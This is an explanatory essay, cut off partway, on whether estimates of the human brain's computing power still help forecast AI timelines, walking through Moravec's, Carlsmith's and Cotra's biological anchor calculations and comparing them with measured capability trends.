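# Whether the human brain is still a useful anchor for AI timelines

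## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will reach some milestone, usually one that compares them with people, such as matching people at most paid work or doing the research that produces better AI. For decades forecasters had little to go on except the human brain. They estimated how much computing the brain does, worked out when machines could do as much, and used that date as a rough guide to when machines would think as well as people. A *brain anchor* is an estimate, based on biology, of how much computing AI needs. It can start from the brain's hardware, a human lifetime of learning, or the evolution that produced the brain.

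One answer in the online debate over AI timelines is that the brain's computing capacity once mattered much more to forecasts than it does today. The brain was the only intelligent system anyone could examine, so forecasters had to use it, even if the estimates were poor. Current AI systems perform near or above human level at many skills, so researchers can now measure how skill changes with resources close to the human range instead of relying on an analogy with the brain.

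This claim is about relative weight, so it allows that the brain may still be somewhat informative. Its weakness is that a system near human level at many skills can still fall short at others, and a forecast concerns the skills that are still missing. A large part of the dispute is over whether we can learn much about the missing skills by measuring the ones already near human level.

### Counting compute

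*Compute* is the field's word for computing resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, includes under it the chips, software and data centres that developers need to build AI systems and run them. Forecasters count the work these machines do in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. (The EU's AI Act has a legal definition, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out: it covers "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving numbers in the usual computer format.)

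FLOP/s measures speed as the number of floating-point operations per second. A machine that runs at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s performs about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP in a day. The two units are easy to confuse, and the difference matters because estimates of the brain's hardware are speeds, while the size of a training run is a total. A forecaster has to choose how many seconds to multiply the brain's speed by before comparing it with a training run.

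*Training compute* is the total FLOP used to produce a model. The largest training runs have probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares this threshold with those of other legal regimes. *Running compute*, also called inference compute, is the compute a finished model uses on each task, such as answering one question.

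To some extent, a developer can achieve the same skill with less training compute by using more compute when the model runs. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that takes $10^{26}$ training FLOP if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only $10^{24}$ if it samples many answers or reasons at length. An estimate of the training compute a skill needs is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how long the model may work on each problem.

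Researchers also find better training methods, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The yearly reduction is called *algorithmic progress*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts it at about a factor of three, so a model that took 10,000 H100s (a type of AI chip) to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. Algorithmic progress can also be defined as the increase over time in the capability that a fixed amount of compute produces, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates of the yearly reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold.

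Some of that spread may come from treating algorithmic progress as one number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a stricter definition. Take an old training method $A$ and a new one $A'$, and let $f(C)$ be the function such that $A'$ with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the performance of $A$ with compute $C$. If $f(10^{24}) = 10$, the new method needs only $10^{23}$ FLOP to match the old one at $10^{24}$. Because $f$ depends on $C$, the same improvement can have a small multiplier in a small run and a much larger one in a large run. A single multiplier therefore applies to a particular scale, which people often leave out when they quote it. The definition also assumes that the old method could match the new one's performance with enough compute, which is not obvious for every pair of methods.

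*Effective compute* combines the two kinds of growth by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, with methods nine times as efficient as those of the base year, amounts to $9 \times 10^{26}$ effective FLOP. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute in pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training, grows more than tenfold a year. According to the same paper, better algorithms may have contributed a factor of 5 to 50 between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4, and effective compute probably rose by a factor of $10^5$ to $10^6$, which implies that raw compute grew about 20,000-fold. The paper also warns that scale and efficiency complement each other, so one cannot safely extrapolate over many factors of ten from gains in only one of them.

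### From a compute requirement to a date

Every forecast that runs through compute has the same skeleton. The forecaster picks a milestone and estimates its *compute requirement* $R$, the effective compute at which he or she expects the milestone to arrive. Call today's effective compute $E$, and let it grow by a factor $g$ each year. The wait in years is then

$$T = \frac{\log_{10} R - \log_{10} E}{\log_{10} g}$$

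The numerator is the gap in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the denominator is how many of them growth covers in a year.

Suppose today is the base year and $E$ is $10^{26}$ FLOP. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, $g$ is 15, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. A requirement of $10^{30}$ FLOP would then be met in 3.4 years, and a requirement of $10^{36}$ in 8.5. The requirements in the table are invented to illustrate the calculation. Each growth rate combines fivefold growth in training compute with a different estimate of algorithmic progress.

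| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Wait if $R = 10^{30}$ | Wait if $R = 10^{33}$ | Wait if $R = 10^{36}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10x | 4.0 years | 7.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 3x | 15x | 3.4 years | 6.0 years | 8.5 years |
| 6x | 30x | 2.7 years | 4.7 years | 6.8 years |
| 60x | 300x | 1.6 years | 2.8 years | 4.0 years |

If effective compute grows fifteenfold each year, an error of one order of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by about ten months. If it only doubled each year, the same error would move the date by more than three years. Errors in the requirement therefore matter less when growth is fast, for as long as that growth lasts. The growth rate needs as much scrutiny as the requirement, because a millionfold increase in $R$ at the highest published rate of algorithmic progress gives nearly the same date as the smaller $R$ at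 the threefold rate.

Real models let $g$ change from year to year. Growth may slow as money or chips run short, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) works out how much delay that would cause. Growth may also speed up, because AI systems can do AI research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes how the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds this feedback into its milestones. The first milestone, the *Automated Coder*, is an AI that fully automates software engineering. Since much AI research is software engineering, such a system would speed up the development of its successors. When $g$ changes, the forecaster adds up growth year by year instead of dividing the gap by a single rate. The forecast date is still the point at which total growth closes the gap.

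Both Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which is the best-known forecast from brain anchors, and the AI Futures Model, which relies on measured trends, have this structure. Forecasters using either approach can take $E$ and $g$ from the same records, but they disagree about $R$.

### Where the requirement comes from

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the older procedure, which projects when available computing will match some anchor point, typically the brain's computational capacity. In a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) found values from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s plausible for the computing power sufficient to match the brain's abilities. A forecaster who starts from this range still has to convert operations per second into the total number of operations needed for training, and has to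 assume that a machine with that much compute could learn what a person learns.

A *capability trend* is a series of measured AI scores that the forecaster plots against time or compute and extrapolates. If the scores are plotted against compute, the compute requirement is the amount at which the line reaches the score the forecaster has chosen as human level.

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that links a model's error or skill to its compute, size and data. A simple version is

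$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$$

where $L$ is the model's error, $C$ is training compute, $L_\infty$ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers that researchers fit to past models. If $b$ were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11 percent of the removable error. For a language model, the error usually concerns how well it predicts the next piece of text, and nobody hires a programmer for that. Getting from the error to useful skill takes another measured relationship, or a guess.

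The *time horizon* is a more direct measure of skill. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives models tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The longest horizon among the 2025 figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was 2.5 hours at 50 percent but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80 percent.

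From 2019 to 2025 the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months, and Sarma and colleagues note signs of acceleration in the more recent data. Forecasters can extrapolate such a trend to a date without considering compute. If a milestone requires a horizon 64 times as long as today's, the horizon must double six times, which would take three and a half years at seven months per doubling or two years at four months.

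If developers stopped enlarging their training runs, the trend against time would probably slow, while the trend against compute might hold. Both are therefore worth measuring, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* partly does this by modelling the horizon as a product of compute and algorithms.

Either line needs an assumption of continuity. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) state this assumption explicitly in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They expect no large jumps in general capability when inputs such as compute and research effort rise gradually, but they place no limit on how fast progress may be in calendar time.

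### Brain hardware and human performance

A "human-level" machine can be one that matches either of two measures, which have little to do with each other. The first is the brain's computing power, meaning how many operations per second its cells perform, or how many a computer would need to do the same job. The second is human performance, such as how long people take over a task, how many questions they get right, or how good their work is. For example, the fact that a skilled programmer needs four hours to fix a particular bug is about human performance, and it would be just as useful to a forecaster who knew nothing about the brain.

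Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with broad human-level ability, are based on human performance. Sarma and colleagues' collection of definitions includes "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Shah and colleagues plan for a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Because these definitions measure performance, a system could meet any of them with a thousandth of the brain's computing power, and having a thousand times as much would not guarantee that it met even one.

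Forecasters who use a brain anchor define the milestone by human performance and estimate the compute needed to reach it from the brain's hardware. Those who extrapolate a capability trend don't use the brain's hardware, but they still need human performance to score models along the way and to define the milestone.

People confuse brain anchors with time horizons, and this leads to bad arguments on both sides. METR has to measure how long its tasks take human professionals, but that doesn't support brain anchors. Time horizons don't use an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, so the thousandfold uncertainty in that estimate doesn't count against them.

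Comparisons of *learning efficiency*, meaning how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of data or compute, are harder to classify. They measure the result by performance, but they also depend on how much data or compute the learner used. For a person, comparing data requires at least a count of the words and images he or she has taken in, and comparing compute still requires an estimate of the brain's computation.

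### Three views of the brain estimates

On one view the brain estimates were reasonable when forecasters had nothing better, and measured capability trends have since replaced them.

Another view is that brain-based anchors never worked. Yudkowsky (2021) calls the method "the trick that never works" in the subtitle of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.

The remaining view is that the brain still informs forecasts, even now that there are AI systems to measure. In line with this view, the essay *Brain Efficiency* says that the brain's efficiency "matters a great deal for AGI timelines".

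## How brain estimates are turned into a forecast

All three views are assessments of the same procedure, which forecasters made more elaborate between the 1970s and 2020. In the simplest version, they only estimate when computers will match the brain's speed. The statistician I. J. Good used roughly this reasoning in 1970, as did DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg some decades later. The classic versions come from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

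### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, traces his interest in the question to the early 1970s, when he worked on computer vision and found his laboratory's mainframe far too slow to process even simple stereo images in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec thought AI also needed faster computers, and he estimated the speed required by comparing switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits. He arrived at about $10^{12}$ operations per second. AI researchers' computers then ran at about $10^6$, so his colleagues found the figure horribly pessimistic.

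In the mid-1980s he tried again, starting from a piece of nerve tissue whose job he could already program a computer to do. The retina, the thin layer of cells at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion before it sends anything on to the brain. Robot vision programs detect edges and motion as well. The calculation, as Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, lays it out, starts from the roughly one million nerve fibres that leave the retina, each of which reports on changes of light in one small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten such images a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. A computer that matches the retina must therefore run at

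$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which brings the whole brain to $10^{14}$.

The weak step is that last multiplication, which assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain computes about as much as a cubic millimetre of retina, whatever its function. In the 1980s version, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got $10^{13}$. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised the estimate tenfold without any new finding about what the rest of the brain computes. To get a date, he plotted the falling cost of computing and looked for the year in which a personal computer would reach the target. In the later version, that year was about 2030.

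*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) quotes Kurzweil's 1999 estimate, which multiplies about $10^{14}$ connections between neurons by 200 calculations per second for each connection, giving $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second. By 2005 Kurzweil was also scaling up from parts of the brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement, needed $10^8$ calculations per second for $10^4$ neurons. That is $10^4$ per neuron, or $10^{15}$ for the $10^{11}$ neurons of a whole brain.

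Both men knew that a fast machine is useless without the right software. Moravec replied that software follows hardware. His 1974 plan was for researchers to evolve the algorithms on the computer as it grew, and in 1998 he still argued that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. If he was right, a hardware forecast is also an AI forecast, give or take a lag, but otherwise it only predicts how powerful computers will be.

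### Four ways to count

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be *enough* to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, given the right software. This is a more careful question than his predecessors asked, because the brain doesn't perform floating-point operations and it is unclear what "the FLOP/s of the brain" would refer to. His analogy is a builder who wants to know whether he has enough bricks for a bridge and can examine only one existing bridge. If the builder counts 100,000 bricks in it, he knows that 100,000 are enough, but not how many fewer a cleverer design would take.

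So a sound estimate of this kind gives an upper bound on the requirement but little information about the lower bound. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the project, expected the upper bound to be informative about the lower bound too, because he thought that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. Carlsmith does not investigate that claim.

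He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

| Method | What the estimator counts | Result | How far Carlsmith trusts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between brain cells, times the FLOP it takes to model each one | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s | Plausible, and the main basis of his conclusion |
| Functional | FLOP/s of an artificial system that does the job of one part of the brain, scaled up to the whole | About $10^{14}$ from the retina | Weak evidence |
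| Limit | The operations that the brain's energy supply could pay for under the laws of physics | At most about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations per second | Probably a true upper bound, though the argument isn't airtight |
| Communication | The rate at which signals cross the brain's connections, converted to FLOP/s | $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s | Not vetted |

The mechanistic method needs the most explanation, since the later forecasts rest on it. Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses, or spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that a spike arrives at each of them between once in ten seconds and once a second. He then allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival:

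$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}) \times (0.1\text{ to }1) \times (1\text{ to }100) = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

Each factor has some support. Several earlier estimates assumed that each neuron fires 100 spikes per second, but the neuroscientist Peter Lennie (2003) calculated that an average of only 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The low figure of one FLOP comes from the simplest model of a synapse, in which a spike adds a fixed number (the strength of the synapse) to the receiving cell's voltage. A computer can imitate this with a single addition. The high figure of 100 FLOP is above a published estimate of 40, which includes how the current through a synapse rises and fades over some milliseconds, to leave a margin for things nobody has thought of.

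A brain model also has to compute whether each neuron fires, given its inputs. There are at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, but the model may have to update each neuron every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, and that makes up for the smaller number of neurons. The amount of computation then depends almost entirely on how detailed a neuron model one thinks is necessary.

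| Model of a single neuron | Computation | FLOP/s for $10^{11}$ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The simple on-off unit of many artificial neural networks | 1 FLOP every 10 ms | $10^{13}$ |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 FLOP per ms | $10^{15}$ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the cell membrane | 120 FLOP per 0.1 ms | $10^{17}$ |
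| A deep neural network trained to imitate one cortical neuron | $10^7$ FLOP per ms | $10^{21}$ |
| A detailed physical model of a cortical neuron | $10^{10}$ FLOP per ms (very rough) | $10^{24}$ |

Carlsmith judges the Hodgkin-Huxley model more than sufficient and uses it as the top of his range. He notes that simpler models have predicted the firing of real neurons fairly well in a number of experiments, and that artificial networks do complex things with units much simpler than any of these models. He also thinks most computational neuroscientists with a view would probably agree with him.

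Learning and the brain's other signalling systems could still raise the total. For learning, he finds that common models of how synapses change require about 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which he has already allowed for. The other systems include hormone-like chemicals that drift between cells, the glial cells that surround neurons, and direct electrical links. He adds nothing for these, because most are slower than ordinary spikes, rarer, or act on whole groups of cells at once. Direct electrical links are fast and precise, but he leaves them out mainly because specialists seem to think they matter little.

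His other methods serve mostly as checks. In the functional method, he gives some weight to estimates from the visual cortex, as a sign that the mechanistic range isn't far too low, but he doubts that the retina is a good guide to the rest of the brain. The physical limit starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. Anders Sandberg (2016) divided the brain's power, about 20 watts, by this minimum to get the ceiling in the table. A FLOP consists of many simpler operations, so the ceiling in FLOP/s should be lower. For the communication method, the research group AI Impacts estimated how many signals cross the brain's connections each second, then multiplied that by the ratio of computing speed to communication speed in a handful of existing computers.

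Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough, and sees less than a 10 percent chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed.

### Why neuroscience leaves the range so wide

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. The human brain has several hundred million times as many neurons.

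Neuroscientists' instruments can record only a limited number of neurons at once, and they can't record or stimulate all the inputs to even one neuron in a living brain. A model of a neuron may therefore fit the data well because the experiment never gave the cell the kinds of input that would expose the model's errors.

A harder problem is that nobody knows what most circuits in the brain are for. A model of a circuit is good enough if its errors don't spoil what the circuit contributes to a task, but researchers can't apply that test without knowing the contribution. They roughly know it for the retina, which explains why Moravec chose the retina and why a large share of modelling successes come from there. Elsewhere they can check only how many spikes a model predicts correctly, which is a poor guide to whether it preserves the circuit's contribution.

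Better instruments might not solve this. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of a well-known old microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter everything. The methods found interesting structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information. This failure was obvious because engineers already knew how the chip works, but a similar failure in studying the brain would not be.

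Dendrites, the branching extensions through which a neuron receives most of its input, are the largest source of doubt about firing decisions. Simple models treat them as only passing signals along, but real dendrites can combine signals in more complicated ways and even produce their own spikes. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained artificial neural networks to reproduce the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron, and needed a network seven layers deep. When they removed one type of receptor from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. The $10^{21}$ in the table is based on the seven-layer network. Carlsmith takes the result seriously but doesn't raise his range because of it, since it was a single unpublished study and a more thorough search might have found a smaller network. The network also had to predict the cell's voltage and the timing of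 individual spikes very precisely, and the brain may not depend on such precision.

Experts mostly start from a default level of detail. Some start with the simplest model that has had any success and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start with the full biophysical complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that anything can be left out. The evidence is too thin to move either group very far, so much of the range in estimates reflects where people put the burden of proof. In a survey of possible brain simulations by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), estimates run from $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, for a model that lumps neurons into populations, to $10^{43}$, for one that follows single molecules.

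Agreement among the older estimates is also weaker evidence than it appears. Nine of those Carlsmith collects, published between 1989 and 2017, multiply the number of synapses by their firing rate and differ mainly in the numbers they use, so if that method is wrong, all nine are wrong.

### From running a brain to training one

By 2020, computers had reached the processing power at which the old procedure predicted human-level AI, but human-level AI had not arrived. A single Nvidia V100 chip delivered about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s and cost around $10,000. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku cost around $1 billion and delivered about $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, above the top of Carlsmith's range.

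The procedure leaves out training. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about $10^{10}$ FLOP to label one picture. Training it took about $10^{19}$ FLOP, a billion times as much. Training turns compute into software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so a forecaster who counts training compute quantifies at least part of the software problem. Moravec could only argue that this problem would solve itself.

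Ajeya Cotra took this step in 2020, in a report that drew on the estimate by Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy. Her milestone was *transformative AI*, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Her framework uses the brain's FLOP/s to estimate how large the trained system has to be, and from that how much training it needs, rather than to predict when machines will be fast enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, examines the report step by step.

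Cotra first converts the estimate of the brain's computing power into an estimate for a machine with the same abilities. Evolution may have built a more or less efficient device than engineers can, so she compares evolved systems with designed ones, and existing AI systems with animals that seem to have similar computing power. One of these comparisons matches DeepMind's StarCraft player with a honeybee, though Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that he doesn't understand it. Cotra settles on assuming that AI needs ten times as much computing power as the brain, so a system with the brain's abilities would run at $10^{16}$ FLOP/s instead of $10^{15}$.

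She also assumes that somebody trains the system in one enormous run. She thought it more likely that transformative AI would emerge from many interacting systems, much as the Industrial Revolution came from many interacting technologies. But she treats the single run as a central estimate, because there are reasons to think it could either overstate or understate the requirement.

Nobody knows how to convert the brain's computing speed into the total computation needed to train an AI, so Cotra tries six approaches. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls them hypotheses about what the training requirement corresponds to in biology. The figures below are as reported by Astral Codex Ten and assume training with 2020 methods.

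| Anchor | What Cotra assumes training takes | Compute requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain does while growing up | $10^{24}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets quick feedback | $10^{30}$ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network with slower feedback | $10^{33}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with very slow feedback | $10^{36}$ | 15% |
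| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90 percent, and Cotra kept the other 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Summaries of her report differ on whether the short or the long horizon gets the 20 percent, but the three neural network anchors total 65 percent in both versions.

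### The lifetime anchor, worked through

A person is a human-level intelligence that somebody has trained, in a manner of speaking, and the training took one childhood. Epoch AI gives the period as birth to age 32. That seems a long time to grow up, but 32 years is almost exactly $10^9$ seconds, which keeps the sum simple:

$$10^{15} \text{ FLOP/s} \times 10^9 \text{ s} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Counting only up to age 18 gives $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, but the cutoff age makes little difference to an order-of-magnitude estimate. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing speed matters more, because the total runs from $10^{22}$ FLOP at $10^{13}$ FLOP/s to $10^{26}$ FLOP at $10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

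An estimate of $10^{24}$ FLOP looks too low, because it is hardly more than OpenAI had already used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Astral Codex Ten remarks that if human-level AI took so little compute, OpenAI should have built it by accident while working toward GPT-4. The natural explanation is that evolution has already fixed much of the brain's structure, including what a baby attends to and how it learns, and the lifetime estimate leaves that out. Cotra therefore gives the anchor a weight of only 5 percent. The distribution she used for it also had a median of about $10^{28}$ FLOP, four orders of magnitude above the bare product.

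### The neural network anchors, worked through

Here Cotra treats the future system as an ordinary neural network of great size and asks what it would cost to train in the ordinary way. One can write the requirement as

$$C = F \times H \times D$$

where $F$ is the FLOP the network uses per second of experience, $H$ is the horizon in seconds, and $D$ is the number of training samples, each of which lasts for one horizon.

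The first factor is the $10^{16}$ from above. To find the third, Cotra assumes that each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in the network) accounts for about 10 FLOP per second, so that the network has about $10^{15}$ parameters. GPT-3 had about $10^{11}$. Scaling laws fitted to earlier machine learning projects then indicate how many samples a network of that size needs. With a horizon of one second the total comes to $10^{30}$ FLOP, which implies about $10^{14}$ samples:

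$$10^{16} \times 1 \times 10^{14} = 10^{30} \text{ FLOP}$$

At one second each, $10^{14}$ samples amount to about three million years of experience. The requirement is a million times the lifetime figure, with a factor of 100,000 coming from the extra experience and a factor of 10 from the penalty for engineering. Choosing between the lifetime anchor and the neural network anchors is in effect a prediction about whether machines will come close to a person's learning efficiency or keep learning as slowly as they did in 2020.

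The horizon is the factor with the least evidence. Epoch AI defines it as the amount of data it takes to determine whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. Finding out takes a second on a slot machine but might take ten years for someone who founds a company. The horizon for a long task depends on whether the system can learn the task from short pieces of it. If good books are mostly good sentences in a row, a network can learn to write them from feedback on sentences, and the horizon is short. If it can learn only by writing an entire book and then finding out whether the book was good, each sample takes as much compute as writing a book, and $C$ rises in proportion.

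| Horizon | $C$ with $F = 10^{16}$ and $D = 10^{14}$ |
|---|---|
| 1 second | $10^{30}$ FLOP |
| 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | $10^{33}$ FLOP |
| 1 million seconds (12 days) | $10^{36}$ FLOP |
| 100 million seconds (3 years) | $10^{38}$ FLOP |

The first three rows reproduce Cotra's three requirements. But Astral Codex Ten describes her horizons as a few minutes, a few hours and a few years, which come to roughly $10^{32}$, $10^{34}$ and $10^{38}$ in this formula. The round numbers are therefore closer to the bottom of each band than to its middle. Cotra's median for the short horizon was about $10^{31}$, which is consistent with this.

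This formula can also magnify an error in the brain estimate. In the lifetime anchor, the estimate enters once, so Carlsmith's uncertainty stays at four orders of magnitude. In the neural network anchors, a higher $F$ also means more parameters, which need more samples. If samples rise in proportion to parameters, the four orders of magnitude become eight, which is more than the difference between the short and long horizons.

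### The genome and evolution

The lifetime anchor ignores what evolution contributed, and the last two anchors are attempts to charge for it. For the evolution anchor Cotra simply adds everything up. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, who worked on their review in 2023, propose an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics. Cotra's own calculation multiplies the time since the first neurons, the number of animals alive at any moment, and the average computation of an animal:

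$$10^{16} \text{ s} \times 10^{20} \text{ animals} \times 10^{5} \text{ FLOP/s} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}$$

The average is so low because she treats all animals as nematodes, which are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the sum. Some discussions of the report give a figure of $10^{45}$, but it doesn't follow from these inputs. To produce it, the average animal would need about $10^9$ FLOP/s, which is Moravec's figure for a human retina.

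Astral Codex Ten regards $10^{41}$ as an extreme upper bound because much of evolution, such as that of Australia's marsupials, presumably wasn't necessary for human intelligence. A developer who searched deliberately should need less. One could object that the sum leaves out the resources needed to simulate an environment for all those animals, which could far exceed those needed to store text. In that case, even this anchor isn't a true upper bound.

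The genome anchor is based on how evolution produced the brain. Evolution searched among small genomes that grow into large brains, rather than specifying each connection. Researchers could perhaps search in a similar way for a compact program that unfolds into a capable network. Cotra therefore keeps the brain's running speed but sets the number of parameters at $7.5 \times 10^8$, the size of the human genome in bytes. With so few parameters, training needs far fewer samples, but the horizon has to be very long because one can't judge a genome until the animal has lived for a while. The two effects largely cancel, and the estimate is about $10^{33}$, the same as for the medium horizon.

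That agreement is hard to defend as confirmation, since the long horizon was itself a choice. Most of the genome has nothing to do with intelligence, and Astral Codex Ten points to a Japanese plant whose genome is fifty times the size of ours. This way of building AI would also differ greatly from current machine learning.

### From six requirements to one date

Cotra's model gives each anchor a broad distribution. Treating each anchor as a single number instead puts 25 percent of the probability at or below $10^{30}$ FLOP and 65 percent at or below $10^{33}$, so the median is $10^{33}$ FLOP. The lowest and highest anchors, which are seventeen orders of magnitude apart, mostly widen the tails.

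What remains is to ask when somebody could pay for it. In 2020 a dollar bought about $10^{17}$ FLOP, so a run of $10^{33}$ would have cost $10^{16}$ dollars, or ten quadrillion. Cotra has three trends eat away at the gap:

- The price of compute halves every 2.5 years.
- Algorithmic progress halves the requirement every 2 to 3 years, down to a floor two or three orders of magnitude below the 2020 level for most anchors.
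- The largest sum anyone spends on a training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a limit of 1 percent of a large country's GDP.

Over twenty years, the first trend cuts the cost about 250-fold and the second, at three years per halving, about 100-fold. The run of $10^{33}$ FLOP would then cost about $400 billion in 2040, when the largest budget would be between $100 billion and $200 billion. The budget would exceed the cost soon afterwards. Cotra's median date, 2052, was later, as expected, since her distributions centre above the round numbers used here and she put 35 percent of her weight on larger requirements or on none of the anchors.

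On these assumptions, effective compute grows about 2.4-fold a year after 2025, so making the horizon a thousand times as long delays the forecast by about eight years. If effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, the delay would be about two and a half years. Astral Codex Ten changed several values in Cotra's spreadsheet, using new weights for the anchors, a spending limit of 0.1 percent of GDP, and a slower fall in the price of compute but faster algorithmic progress. These changes moved the median by thirteen years.

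## The view that measured trends have replaced the brain

The brain comes into Cotra's calculation only through the compute requirement, and people who think measurement has replaced the brain want to replace that one number. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proxy deserves much weight only until someone can measure the quantity it stands for.
2. Brain anchors are a proxy for the compute that AI needs to match human skills.
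3. AI systems now perform near human level at many skills, so researchers can measure how skill changes with compute in that range.
4. Those measurements also indicate how much compute the missing skills will take.
5. Brain anchors therefore add little to a forecast now.

Steps 3 and 4 are empirical, and they could hold for some skills and fail for others.

Step 1 is a rule of method, and it is a bit too strong. A measurement can be so imprecise that the proxy is still worth consulting. Suppose a forecaster has two estimates of the requirement with independent errors, and the typical error is $\sigma_m$ orders of magnitude for the measured trend and $\sigma_b$ for the brain anchor. If she weights each estimate by one over its squared error, which is the usual way to combine them, the brain anchor's share is

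$$w_b = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_b^2}$$

If the trend estimate is typically off by one order of magnitude and the brain estimate by three, the brain estimate gets 10 percent of the weight. If both are typically off by three, it gets half. So the brain estimate gets little weight only if the trend estimate is much more precise.

Cotra considered the alternative in 2020 and rejected it, for reasons Matthew Barnett quotes in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*. She describes a forecaster who plots how impressive AI systems are, perhaps judging from board games and language tests, and extends the line until the systems are impressive enough. Her main objection was that nobody could say what the vertical axis of such a chart measured. In effect, she thought step 3 was false at the time. Forecasters who disagree with her today have to name an axis, and they have proposed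 several.

### From prediction error to a training run

Barnett's candidate is the prediction error of language models. In 2021 he extended a line through past models' errors until it reached his estimate of human level. He later noticed that he had set human level at roughly the error that no amount of compute removes, the $L_\infty$ of a scaling law, so the law implied that human-level AI would take infinite compute. He needed a point slightly above that minimum and a reason to consider it close enough.

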